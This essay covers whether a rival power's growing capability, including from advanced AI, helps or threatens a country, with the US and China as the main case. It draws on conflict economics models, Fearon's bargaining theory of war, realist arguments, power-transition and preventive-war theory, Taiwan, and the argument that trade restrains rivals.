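# AI, Trade and War between Rival Powers: When Foreign Intelligence Becomes a Threat

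## How another country's intelligence can enrich or endanger its neighbours

Trade and military rivalry are two of the main ways in which one country's abilities affect people in another. Through trade, a more capable country usually makes its neighbours richer, because it sells them better and cheaper goods and they can copy its ideas. Through rivalry, it can make them poorer or less safe, because it can also use its abilities to seize, damage or threaten what they have. Intelligence here means the ability of people or machines to solve problems, not spying. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has made it more pressing to ask whether a country gains or loses from a rival's abilities, above all for the United States and China. AI could raise a country's abilities quickly, and it could improve skill at attack by more, or by less, than skill at production.

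### Gains from trade and shared ideas

The case for welcoming foreign ability goes back to Adam Smith and David Ricardo. In Ricardo's 1817 example, Portugal needs less labour than England to make both wine and cloth. A given quantity of wine takes a year's work from 80 men in Portugal and 120 in England, and a given quantity of cloth takes 90 in Portugal and 100 in England. Both countries still gain if they swap these quantities one for one. England gets its wine for the work of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth for the work of 80 instead of 90. Each country does best to make the good in which it has a comparative advantage, meaning the one it gives up less to produce than the other country does.

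Countries can gain from trade even when they are similar. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Interstate Conflict and International Trade*, note that firms can cut costs by producing for a world market and buyers can get a wider choice of goods. Trade may also give a country access to better technology than its own.

Ideas spread further than goods because any number of people can use an idea at once. Shortly before the First World War, German chemists worked out how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. Farmers all over the world now use fertiliser made this way, which takes nothing away from German farmers. But during the war, Germany used the same process to make nitrates for explosives after the British blockade cut off its imports from Chile.

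Foreign progress can hurt a country even in peacetime. If a foreign country gets better at making the goods its neighbour exports, their price falls and the neighbour earns less. In the standard theory this loss is limited, because trade never leaves a country as a whole worse off than if it had made everything for itself. *Trade, Insecurity, and the Costs of Conflict* (Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2022) points out that this limit depends on everyone's property being perfectly secure and security costing nothing. Without those conditions, a country can also lose what it made for itself.

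### The economics of production and conflict

Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that people put their efforts into either producing goods or appropriating goods that others have produced. Economists studied mainly production for most of the next century. In 1954, Trygve Haavelmo became probably the first economist to include conflict in a model of a whole economy (Skaperdas and Vaidya, *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, 2025). The model had no discernible influence, according to Garfinkel and Skaperdas (*Economics of Conflict*, 2007). Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman led the revival of the subject decades later.

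In these models, conflict differs from factory work because each side's effort cancels part of the other's instead of adding to it. Both sides can therefore work harder and end up with less.

Talented people can produce wealth or take it from others. In *Entrepreneurship*, Baumol (1990) argued that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in which activities reward those people most. Respectable Romans could grow rich from land, lending and public office, but not from commerce or industry. Cicero, an honest governor of Cilicia by the standards of the day, came home with 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times the annual income he had once described as enough for a life of luxury. Baumol conceded that such cases illustrate the argument but hardly prove it. Among states, the rewards depend less on law and custom, since no authority stands above them, and more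 on technology. Cheap and effective weapons make seizing wealth more attractive relative to producing it.

In the usual model, two countries hold arms G₁ and G₂, and the first country's chance of winning, or its share of whatever the two divide under threat of war, is G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ). The exponent m, the decisiveness of conflict, measures how much a lead in arms increases a country's share. A country with twice its rival's arms gets 59 percent when m is one half, 67 percent when m is 1, and 80 percent when m is 2.

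In an illustrative model, two imaginary countries, Home and Rival, each split resources R between arms G and goods. Their relative arms determine how they share their combined goods. Moving a unit from goods to arms raises Home's share but shrinks the total, so Home arms until these effects balance. When the countries are equal, one more unit of arms raises Home's share by m/(4G), where m measures how strongly relative arms affect the shares. The total stock of goods is 2(R − G), and Home loses half of each unit of goods given up. Setting m/(4G) × 2(R − G) equal to 1/2 gives G = mR/(1 + m), which leaves each country R/(1 + m) to consume.

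With R = 100 and m = 1, each spends 50 on arms and consumes 50. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time from this baseline, and then two together.

| What changes | Home spends on arms | Home consumes | Rival consumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rival's resources double to 200 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Rival becomes twice as good at making goods | 62 | 88 | 62 |
| Rival becomes twice as good at making arms | 59 | 41 | 59 |
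| Decisiveness m rises from 1 to 2 | 67 | 33 | 33 |
| Rival's resources double and m rises to 2 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Home gains when Rival grows, even though the two are armed against each other. Home then puts three quarters of its resources into arms, makes only 25 units of goods, and lives largely on what Rival produces. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side gets more from an extra unit of arms than from an extra unit of work, so it arms more heavily for its size and catches up. If Rival becomes better only at making goods, Home gains even more. Rival then gives up more goods for each person it moves out of production, so it arms less, and Home ends up with more than Rival does.

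Greater foreign skill at making arms has the opposite effect, lowering Home's consumption by 9 units. A rise in decisiveness hurts both countries, even though neither has become less capable. In the last row the two changes cancel, so Home consumes 50, as it did at the start, but it now makes no goods.

A second illustration has no goods. Home and Rival compete for a fixed prize worth 100, say an oilfield, with m = 1. Each spends 25 on arms, wins 50 on average, and has a net gain of 25. Then Rival becomes twice as efficient at making arms. Each country now spends about 22. Home wins a third of the time, so its net gain falls to 33 − 22 = 11, while Rival's rises to 44. Rival's greater efficiency creates nothing that Home could share in. A shift "from production to destruction" is a move from the first kind of world towards this one, in which a rival uses less of its ability to add to what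 exists and more to take a larger part of it.

The sizes of these numbers mean little. The imaginary countries spend half their resources on arms because everything they make can be seized, whereas military spending averaged 2.4 percent of national income across the world in 2020, according to Garfinkel and colleagues. Most goods in most places are fairly secure. France and Germany fought two ruinous wars in the twentieth century and now spend almost nothing on guarding against each other. Conflict is still costly. Garfinkel and colleagues cite an estimate that conflict between 1954 and 2005 lowered consumption by 9 percent on average, and by more than half in Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

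The direction of the results depends less on modelling choices than their size does, but it still depends on them. Rich and poor end up with equal shares only under simple assumptions about production, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that the result need not hold under richer ones. The formula for winning also matters. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares the ratio formula with one in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. Under the ratio formula, an unarmed country loses everything to a rival with any arms at all, so disarmament cannot last, whereas under the difference formula the unarmed country keeps some chance of winning. The decisiveness of conflict, m, is very hard to measure, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew in 2007 of no attempt to estimate such formulas from data. Any claim that a new technology has made conflict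 more decisive is therefore a judgement.

### Why anyone fights a costly war

In the model so far, it makes no difference on average whether the two countries fight for everything or divide it in proportion to their arms. If fighting destroys anything, dividing is better for both. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the central puzzle about war is why two sides who know beforehand that they will both lose something by fighting don't agree on the likely outcome instead.

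In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100. Either can instead go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that leaves each of them with more than $30. Those splits make up the bargaining range. More generally, suppose A's chance of winning is p and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, as fractions of the value of what they are fighting over. If both sides are risk-neutral, the bargaining range for A's share runs from p − c_A to p + c_B.

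In that formula, the width of the range is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. A more valuable prize leaves less room, because the same damage is then smaller relative to the prize. When a rival grows stronger, the range shifts but does not narrow. The weaker side loses by having to accept worse terms, but accepting them is still better for it than fighting, so a rival's strength alone does not explain war.

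The result assumes that leaders are not risk-seeking and that the thing in dispute can be divided. Fearon thought true indivisibility was rare, because states can add side payments or link one issue to another. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible things are a case of the commitment problem described below. That leaves two standard explanations for war between rational leaders.

One is private information, together with a motive to misrepresent it. If both sides in the $100 example are sure of winning, each values war at $80 and no split will satisfy both. Telling each other the truth would solve this, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength or resolve, so neither has reason to believe the other. The need for secrecy can be as much of an obstacle as bluffing. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the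 Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan knew more about both armies, thanks to better spying and recent reforms of its own forces. It could not use that knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe it and explaining how it meant to win might have spoiled the plan.

The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one of them cannot be held to it later. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The same problem arises when power is shifting, because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, and its rival may be tempted to start a preventive war.

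A first-strike advantage, the gain from attacking before the other side does, also creates a commitment problem. In the $100 example, if whoever attacks first wins 60 percent of the time, each side can expect to get 60 − 20 = $40 by striking, so only splits that give each side between $40 and $60 are safe. If the attacker wins more than 70 percent of the time, no split is safe, although both sides would still prefer many of them to war. Fearon doubted that this extreme case has caused many wars. European leaders in July 1914, for example, had lived in peace for years with much the same weapons. The more plausible danger is that a narrow range of safe splits makes the other obstacles to a deal harder to overcome.

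### Attack, defence and the security dilemma

The size of a first-strike advantage depends on weapons and geography, which the political scientist Robert Jervis had already made central to the study of war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how the steps that one state takes for its own safety often make other states less safe. When the others respond in kind, all of them can end up worse off, even if they want only to keep what they have. Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also take German colonies and stop German trade, whatever the British intended.

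The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether a state can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If it can, its neighbours can protect themselves without alarming it. It also depends on the offence-defence balance. Jervis defines attack as having the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own.

The offence-defence balance covers two separate questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar that the other side spends on attack. This matters mostly for arms races. If defence is cheap, a state can restore its safety by adding less than its rival did, and the race dies down. The second is whether it is better to strike or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. This matters mostly in crises, when a state that fears attack must decide whether to go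 first.

Decisiveness is how much a lead in arms is worth to whichever side has it, while the offence-defence balance is the advantage of attacking over defending when arms are equal. Garfinkel and Skaperdas include the balance in the formula as a separate weight on one side's arms. A technology could change one without changing the other.

Statesmen have misjudged whether attack or defence has the advantage. Bismarck's quick victories persuaded Europe before 1914 that attack would succeed, but trenches and machine guns favoured the defence, and enormous numbers of soldiers died. Britain and France then expected defence to dominate the next war too, but the Germans found a way round their defences. Jervis's account of 1914 suggests that a false belief in the power of attack can do much of the same harm as a true one, which matters for any new weapon that nobody has yet used at scale.

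Fearon accepted that the security dilemma feeds arms races but denied that it explains war by itself, because two frightened states could still strike a bargain. An advantage to the attacker does not always make a bargain harder to reach, either. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, leaders who care most about survival may find war less attractive. This objection works better against loose talk of "spirals" than against Jervis's point about timing, since a side that gains by striking first cannot credibly promise to wait.

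### Four questions of fact

People who accept all of this theory can still disagree about whether a cleverer China is bad for Americans, or a cleverer America bad for the Chinese. They disagree mainly about four questions, and there is relevant evidence on each.

A rival's advanced AI may enrich or endanger Home, depending on whether it helps attackers more than it helps producers and defenders. In the table above, doubling a rival's skill raises Home from 50 to 88 or lowers it to 41, depending on what the skill is for.

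Trade raises the opportunity cost of war, which is what a country's people would consume in peace minus what they would consume in war. This should widen the bargaining range and so make war less likely, but trade also changes how much countries can spend on arms and how much they want to spend.

Is AI making the United States and China more dependent on each other, or less? Even if trade restrains rivals, it can restrain these two only while they keep trading things that each would miss.

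AI might shift power too fast for a bargain to hold. If a rival gains strength slowly, the two sides can adjust the terms year by year. But if it might gain a decisive lead within a year or two, it would have to promise now not to use that lead, and the other side would have to decide beforehand whether to believe the promise.

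## The case that a rival's growing capability is a threat

In the simple model of the last section, Home ends up better off when Rival grows richer, even though both keep arming. Many scholars of international politics doubt that governments can safely think this way about a rival great power. The best known of them are realists, who hold that states compete for power because no authority above them will protect them. Realists disagree about which powers are dangerous and when, but they all distrust any reassurance that depends on a rival's good behaviour.

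### Capabilities and intentions

The political scientist John Mearsheimer makes the starkest version of the case in *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (2014). He starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some means of attack, no state can be certain what others intend, states put survival before all other goals, and they pursue it in fairly sensible ways.

The argument rests mostly on the fact that outsiders can count a rival's ships, missiles and factories but can't observe its leaders' intentions or know who will be in charge in ten years. A warship that China orders today will still be at sea under leaders who are unknown now. A government that misjudges a rival's intentions may not survive the mistake, and there is no higher authority it can call on for protection.

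Mearsheimer concludes that a great power is safest when it dominates its own region and no other great power dominates another. The United States reached that position in the Western Hemisphere by the end of the nineteenth century, then helped to defeat or contain imperial Germany, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. He argues that a strong China would want the same position in Asia and would try to push American forces out. His argument depends on Chinese leaders being much like American ones, not more aggressive.

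Mearsheimer accepts that a sharp slowdown in China's economy might be bad for American prosperity, and worse for the world's, but would still welcome it because he puts security first. A slowdown would be hard to bring about, however. Cutting trade would improve America's relative position only if the United States could find new trading partners and China could not, and European countries would happily take over the business. British officials debated the same question about Germany before 1914 and went on trading, because they decided that Germany could replace Britain as a trading partner more easily than the reverse. Mearsheimer therefore recommends containing China through an alliance with its neighbours to stop it expanding, and thinks that a good deal of trade could continue.

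Zbigniew Brzezinski, once President Carter's national security adviser, took the other side in a debate with Mearsheimer (2004). Brzezinski thought Chinese leaders knew that trying to dislodge the United States would be futile and that their influence would spread furthest if they were cautious. Mearsheimer later answered that caution can't work for long, because China's neighbours will judge it by what it can do, whatever it says, and they have a reason to press their territorial claims while it is still fairly weak.

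Mearsheimer's predictions have had mixed results since 2014. He expected arms races, export controls on militarily useful technology and limits on what Chinese students could study in the United States, and all of these have happened. He also expected Russia to join India, Japan and Vietnam in an American-led coalition against China. Instead, Russia and China declared a friendship without limits in February 2022, and Russia has relied heavily on Chinese trade since it invaded Ukraine.

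### When power looks threatening

Russia's choice makes more sense under the theory of another realist, Stephen Walt, who argued in the 1980s that states ally against whoever threatens them most, not necessarily the strongest state. How threatening a state looks depends on its power, how close it is, how well its forces can attack, and what others think it intends. Russia's neighbour China is more powerful than any European country, but Russian leaders think the West is more hostile to them. Reading notes from MIT give the example of Britain in 1939, which saw Nazi Germany as a grave threat and the United States, with a far larger economy, as a possible ally.

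If a rival's intentions matter, so does whether governments can know them, and sometimes they learn enough to act. Powell describes British officials in 1938 who still thought Hitler might stop after taking Austria and the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia. A few days before war broke out in 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way of accommodating Hitler's demands in the east. Britain went to war after becoming surer of Hitler's aims.

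A realist could reply that this knowledge came late, and that nobody can learn the intentions of a leader who has not yet taken office. This is a good reply for decisions with long lead times, such as how large a navy to build, but it is weaker for most trade, which a government can cut back if its view of the other side changes.

### Relative gains

Realists also think that rivalry can prevent deals that would make both sides richer. When Grieco (1988) wrote *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, most of their opponents thought states could cooperate without a world government, because each cared mainly about its own gains and institutions could discourage cheating. Grieco objected that these scholars had misunderstood how the lack of a higher authority affects states. Suppose a trade deal would raise Home's income by 2 percent and Rival's by 6 percent. Home may refuse, because Rival could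 turn its larger gain into arms.

Scholars of European integration had thought this worry was fading. Ernst Haas wrote in 1968 that western European governments were arguing less about their shares of the gains and more about how to increase the total.

Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell each built models to find out when relative gains matter. Snidal found that they matter most when there are only two important states. They matter less as the number grows, because a state that refuses a good deal loses ground to all those that accept one. Powell found that their importance depends on whether fighting would do little enough damage to be a real option, since a rival's larger gain does little harm if the rival can't benefit from using it in a war. Snidal and Powell debated the question with Grieco in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco accused Snidal of choosing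 assumptions that avoided the realist argument, and thought Powell's model useful but incomplete.

The United States and China are close to Snidal's worst case in military matters, where each treats the other as its main rival. They are far from it in trade, where other countries would take over much of the trade that either gave up. The last section's model also gives some reason to doubt that a rival's larger gain is harmful in itself, because in that model Rival's skill at making arms hurts Home, but its wealth does not.

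### Rising and ruling powers

Other scholars worry less about how strong a rival is than about the moment when it catches up. A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that industrialisation can shift power between countries faster than the international order adjusts. He and Jacek Kugler later developed this into power-transition theory, which holds that the danger is greatest when a challenger that dislikes the existing rules catches up with the state that made them. Robert Gilpin argued similarly in 1981 that the leading state's order becomes more expensive to uphold while its lead shrinks, until the rules no longer match the distribution of power. He thought a great war had usually resolved this mismatch in the past.

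Graham Allison of Harvard popularized the idea as the "Thucydides Trap", named after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison listed sixteen cases from the past five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, twelve of which ended in war.

Allison still sees the danger. Xu (2026), in *Graham Allison Sees 'Mutual Deterrence' Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations*, reports on Allison's talk at Davos, which compared the present with the years from 1910 to 1914. Britain and Germany did not want to fight each other, but the murder of an archduke in Sarajevo led within five weeks to a war that drew in both. Allison thought Taiwan was the most likely trigger today. The term "Thucydides Trap" has also entered diplomacy. Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape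 the Thucydides Trap*, quotes Xi Jinping saying at the White House in September 2026 that the trap "can be overcome".

Allison's count of twelve wars in sixteen cases doesn't mean that a power transition carries a 75 percent chance of war. He picked the cases by judgement, and another historian could reasonably split some, merge others and add more. The list also has no comparison group. Great powers fought each other often in those centuries, so we can't tell whether a transition raises the risk without knowing how often they fought when no transition was under way.

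The roles of rising and ruling power are also less clear than the list suggests. Allison counts Germany before 1914 as a rising power facing Britain, but the political scientist Jack Levy notes in *Preventive War* that German leaders wanted war to block the rise of Russia. They feared that by 1917 they might no longer be able to defeat Russia and France together. Allison counts Japan in 1941 as a rising power facing the United States, but Levy describes Japanese leaders who were short of raw materials and knew they could not keep up with American economic power. In two of the most famous cases, then, a government went to war partly because it expected to fall behind.

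Fourteen of Allison's cases also began before nuclear weapons existed. The other two, the Cold War and the rise of a reunited Germany within Europe after 1990, did not lead to war between the powers concerned. Two cases prove little, but they are the most like the present in this respect. In *Understanding change in times of crises*, He, Wivel and colleagues (2026) take hope from the largely peaceful end of the Cold War, which they treat as a transition from two leading powers to one. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States' rival collapsed in 1991 rather than overtaking it.

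### Fighting now to avoid weakness later

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it fears being weaker later. Levy distinguishes it from pre-emption, in which a state expects an imminent attack and wants to strike first. A government that pre-empts would rather not fight at all, whereas one that starts a preventive war prefers war now to the risk of a worse war later.

In a simple example, a declining state and its rising rival dispute a prize worth 1 this year and 1 next year. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.7. The winner keeps the prize for both years, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so war today is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to the declining state.

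If the declining state keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year the rising state will be stronger and will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is its new chance of winning minus 0.1. The table compares the two choices.

| Chance of winning next year | Share in next year's deal | Best peaceful deal over both years | War today | Choice |
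|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | Peace |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Either |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | War |

In the last row, war gives the declining state 1.3 and the rising state 0.5, and destroys 0.2. Both would still do better with a peaceful split of 1.4 and 0.6. But that split would require the rising state to hand over 0.4 next year, when it could get away with handing over 0.1. Because it cannot commit to handing over the larger amount, the declining state fights.

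The cut-off depends on which state can drive the harder bargain next year. If the declining state could claim everything beyond what the rising state would get by fighting, a 0.2 chance of winning would give it 0.3 next year and 1.3 in all. It would then be indifferent between war and peace, and would fight only if its decline were steeper. Powell's general result, which uses this more generous assumption, is that war follows when power shifts by more in one period than the bargaining surplus, which is what is left to divide after each side has received what it could get by fighting.

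Powell also found that war can start without a sudden shift in power. A state that deters its rival has to pay for arms every year. If it expects those payments to add up to more than the cost of a war that might remove the threat, it may choose war.

The cost of fighting matters as much as the speed of decline. If war cost the declining state more than 0.4, fighting today would be worth less than 1, which the state could get by peacefully taking the whole prize this year. No decline, however steep, would then make war the better choice, provided the rising state would give way for now.

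Governments have often reasoned like this. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 partly because Russia was about to complete the Trans-Siberian railway, which would let it move troops east much faster. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. Both times, Israel feared a jump across a threshold rather than gradual growth. Levy thinks such jumps may matter more than the slow changes in population, output and army size that statistical studies usually measure.

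Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) lists what should strengthen the motive for preventive war: how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely a later war seems, and how good its chances are now. But Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death, and many declining states have not fought. Britain did not go to war to stop the United States overtaking it in the late nineteenth century. The United States let the Soviet Union and China acquire nuclear weapons. Britain and France let Germany send troops into the Rhineland in 1936, though their odds in a war would have been better then than in 1939.

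Some scholars have tried to explain why governments hold back from preventive war. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, argued that declining authoritarian leaders have often started such wars but that no democracy ever has. Levy thinks this is too strong, though democracies may well be more reluctant. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which President Bush's government justified mainly by the fear of an Iraqi bomb, is hard to reconcile with Schweller's claim.

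That war also shows that a mistaken belief about a rival's power can lead to an attack, since Saddam Hussein had no nuclear programme in 2003. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue, according to Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, that preventive war requires uncertainty about whether a shift in power is under way. A state that wants to change the balance has reason to hide its efforts, so its rivals may attack when there is nothing to stop. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) add that economic shifts large and fast enough to cause a preventive war are "exceedingly rare". Ordinary growth, even at the pace China kept up for thirty years, usually leaves rivals time to adjust the terms between them.

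### Powers that have peaked

Michael Beckley and Hal Brands draw a different lesson from Germany and Japan. In *Danger Zone* (2022), they argue that the most dangerous power is one that has risen quickly and alarmed its neighbours, and then sees its growth slow before it has got what it wants. Leaders who expect their country to be stronger in ten years can wait, but those who think it has peaked must act soon or give up. Beckley and Brands believe China is now in this position, with slower growth, a shrinking workforce and neighbours who are arming against it.

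This fits the arithmetic above, in which the state that expects to weaken starts the war. It also complicates Mearsheimer's hope that China's growth will slow, because a slowdown might make the United States safer in thirty years but less safe in the next ten. Even Brzezinski, the optimist in the 2004 debate, made an exception for the case where social unrest tempted China's leaders to exploit nationalism.

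Leaders, however, rarely know that they are at a peak. A country's military lead can also grow while its economy slows, because its government spends more of its income on arms or because earlier spending starts to produce results, and then there is less reason to hurry. Stalled powers also don't always attack their rivals. Japan's boom ended around 1990, and Japan, a democracy under American protection, attacked nobody. The Soviet economy stagnated for more than a decade before the country fell apart, and its leaders never attacked the United States. Beckley and Brands have identified a motive that some governments have had, but we can't judge from the motive alone how likely a war is.

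### Nuclear weapons and Taiwan

In *What explains increasing risk of military conflict* (2026), James Fearon, whose bargaining theory the last section described, doubts that the usual realist story fits the United States and China at all. He points out that they have no territorial dispute with each other and that an ocean separates them. Neither could plausibly invade the other, and nuclear weapons make that unlikely to change, whatever happens to their economies or conventional forces. A nuclear power doesn't need allies to keep its own territory. If a country can no longer use economic strength to conquer its rival, it is hard to see why either should fear the other's growth as Sparta feared that of Athens.

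Fearon answers that the conflict comes from aims that have little to do with either country's territorial safety. One source is the clash between types of government. Dictators worry constantly about coups and uprisings, and they know that American governments have usually preferred democracies. NATO's help for the rebels who overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in Libya in 2011 gave them reason to think that the United States might support a revolt, which it can't credibly promise not to do. To Beijing, the United States therefore looks like the power that wants to change the status quo.

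The other is nationalism, above all over Taiwan. China's 1982 constitution calls reunification a sacred duty, and Fearon thinks that Xi and millions of other Chinese people sincerely believe this. Taiwan is also a prosperous Chinese democracy, which makes it an unwelcome example for a one-party state. Most people in Taiwan firmly oppose being part of China. In principle, the two sides could agree to give China formal sovereignty while Taiwan kept governing itself. But Beijing can't credibly promise to respect such a deal, especially after what happened in Hong Kong, so the choice is close to all or nothing.

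These aims lead both sides to arm, which can itself create danger. China would like to be so strong that it could win without fighting, while Taiwan, the United States and Japan hope to deter it. Each side may come to fear that its chances will get worse. Fearon thinks Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022 partly because his chances seemed likely to worsen once Ukraine acquired more long-range missiles. Fearon also thinks present forces in the western Pacific give a large advantage to whoever strikes first. Still, an arms race can end in stable deterrence, and an American president might decide that Taiwan isn't worth a war.

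Mearsheimer agrees that nuclear weapons rule out a preventive attack on China, but he doesn't think they make a smaller war unlikely. A war in central Europe during the Cold War would probably have become nuclear, and fear of this made both sides careful. A war over Taiwan or islands in the South China Sea would be fought largely at sea, where Mearsheimer thinks the risk of escalation is lower. Leaders expect such a war to cost less, so they are more likely to start one. In the terms of the worked example, nuclear weapons push the cost of total war far above 0.4, but leaders who believe they can keep a war limited may still put its cost near 0.1. He et al. are more hopeful. They accept that there could be a large war over Taiwan, but think that nuclear weapons and a military advantage for defenders make a major war between the two powers unlikely.

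Fearon and the realists disagree less than it first appears. Fearon accepts that controlling Taiwan would make it easier for China to put pressure on Japan, whose southern islands are exposed, and that the United States worries about shipping routes in the region. These are ordinary concerns about power. Mearsheimer counts a state's freedom to make its own policy as part of its survival, and a government that fears a foreign-backed revolt is worried about something close to losing that freedom.

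The claim about types of government is harder to test. If China is arming because it fears American support for democracy, its buildup should slow as the United States loses interest in spreading democracy. Fearon thinks that interest may be fading under President Trump, but he guesses that Xi will not feel fully reassured, since American policy could swing back. If so, continued arming would fit the theory as well as a slowdown would. The claim about Taiwan has firmer support, because China states its aim openly and has built forces suited to it.

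### Capability and existing disputes

The realist claim that holds up best is narrower than Mearsheimer's. It is that a rival's capability is dangerous mainly when it bears on an existing dispute. France has enough nuclear warheads to destroy Britain, but British governments don't worry about it. Britain could accept American growth around 1900 partly because the two countries had little left to fight about, and they settled a quarrel over the Alaskan border by arbitration. Levy expects preventive war to be more likely where there is a continuing rivalry or an unresolved territorial claim, and knows of no war caused by fear of decline alone.

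A stronger state may, however, press claims that it once left alone. Mearsheimer notes that China had settled seventeen of its twenty-three border conflicts since 1949, often by making concessions, but he expects a more powerful China to settle the other six on its own terms. The concessions support a milder view of China, but most date from years when it was weaker, and Beijing has never offered a territorial compromise over Taiwan.

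It also isn't always clear which capabilities matter in a dispute. A Chinese advance in submarine tracking could greatly affect the military balance in the Taiwan Strait, unlike an advance in cancer drugs. But much of what makes a country rich, such as good engineers, cheap electricity and fast computers, can also strengthen its military.

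## The case that trade restrains rivals

A country that goes to war with a trading partner usually loses the trade. For nearly three centuries, defenders of commerce have argued that this prospect helps keep governments at peace. They can accept the realist point that a rival's wealth pays for weapons, because they claim the same wealth gives both sides more to lose from a war.

### From Montesquieu to Angell

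Montesquieu argued in 1748 that commerce encourages peace, partly because merchants can move their money. He thought rulers had to govern more wisely because the richest trader had only "invisible wealth" and could send it anywhere (quoted in Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, *Investing in the Peace*, 2001). In 1795, Immanuel Kant thought that lasting peace also needed republican governments and a league of nations.

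Norman Angell gave the argument its best-known form in *The Great Illusion* (1910). Writing about the naval race between Britain and Germany, he disputed the belief that a country grows richer by conquering others. He argued that modern wealth rests on credit and contracts. A conqueror who seizes property destroys the credit that gives it value and damages his own economy, which depends on the same credit. If he leaves property alone, he gains nothing. For example, the Alsatians kept their farms and factories when Germany annexed Alsace in 1871. Angell also pointed out that Belgian three percent bonds sold at 96 and German ones at 82, so investors trusted a small country at least as much as a great military power.

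In the preface to the 1913 edition, Angell wrote that the argument was "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile", though critics often remember him as saying that war had become impossible. He had already faced this misreading when the First Balkan War broke out in 1912 and a London magazine announced his "debacle". He replied that the illusion concerned war's benefits, not its likelihood, which depended on whether governments were wise or foolish. The war of 1914 therefore doesn't refute him, but it does show that a sound argument gives little protection against leaders who don't believe it.

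He did overstate the case. Jones (1915), in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, replied that a conqueror could gain economically, but could expect to gain much less than the war would cost. This weaker claim is easier to defend and is enough to support the argument for peace.

### Lost trade as a cost of war

The simplest way trade could prevent war is by making war more expensive. In the earlier example of two sides dividing $100, fighting costs each side $20, so each prefers any share above $30 to war. If war would also end trade worth $10 to each side, each would accept any share above $20, which would widen the bargaining range.

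Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) apply this idea to the United States and China. Each can now do the other serious economic harm, but neither has done so in full. Natalucci and Rebucci compare this standoff to the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War and argue that it prevents further decoupling. But a government could hold back from an all-out trade war and still fight over Taiwan, if it cared enough about the island.

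Gartzke and colleagues object that trade should make no difference in most disputes, even in theory. In their example, state A makes one offer, which state B either accepts or rejects by going to war. Fighting would cost A $20. It would cost B between $0 and $40, and only B knows the exact figure. A offers $30, which is enough for a B with average costs, but a B with lower costs fights. Now add trade worth $10 to each side. A knows that B has more to lose, so it cuts its offer to $20 and keeps the benefit of B's greater reluctance to fight. B still receives $30 in all, so half of the possible Bs still fight and war is as likely as before.

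Without trade, however, A's best offer in this example is $40, not $30. B then fights only if its costs are below $10, which happens a quarter of the time, and A can expect $52.50 instead of $50. With trade, A's best offer is still $40, but B now receives $50 in all, which is at least as much as it could get by fighting, whatever its costs. The risk of war falls from one in four to zero, because A also stands to lose $10 and has less reason to gamble on a low offer. Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, likewise conclude that the prospect of losing trade reduces the risk of war when the two sides have private information.

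The effect of trade depends on which side relies on it. If only B gains the $10, the risk of war still falls, to one in eight, but A cuts its offer to $35. Relying on a rival makes peace more likely but worsens the terms a country gets, so a government might want less trade even if it believes that trade prevents war.

A government may also want to cut trade to deter an attack. ESSEC Business School's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest* describes a 2026 article by Damien Besancenot and Radu Vranceanu in which two superpowers with linked economies might fight over a contested territory. As an invented example, suppose that keeping Taiwan out of Beijing's hands is worth 5 to the United States, but that by defending it the United States would lose 4 to destruction and 2 in trade. It would stay out, and China, knowing this, could attack. If the United States had already cut its trade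 with China so far that war would mean losing only another 0.5, it would fight, and China might then leave Taiwan alone. The prospect of losing trade can therefore discourage the defender as well as the attacker, and when the territory belongs to a third party, the defender's reluctance may be the greater danger.

### Ways to show resolve without fighting

Governments sometimes fight because neither can prove how determined it is. Gartzke and colleagues think that trade and investment help mainly by giving them a less destructive way to prove it. A government that would rather back down than fight won't give up profitable business to bluff. One that is ready to fight expects to lose that business anyway, so it gives up less by cutting ties early. When it does, its rival can conclude that it is willing to fight and offer better terms.

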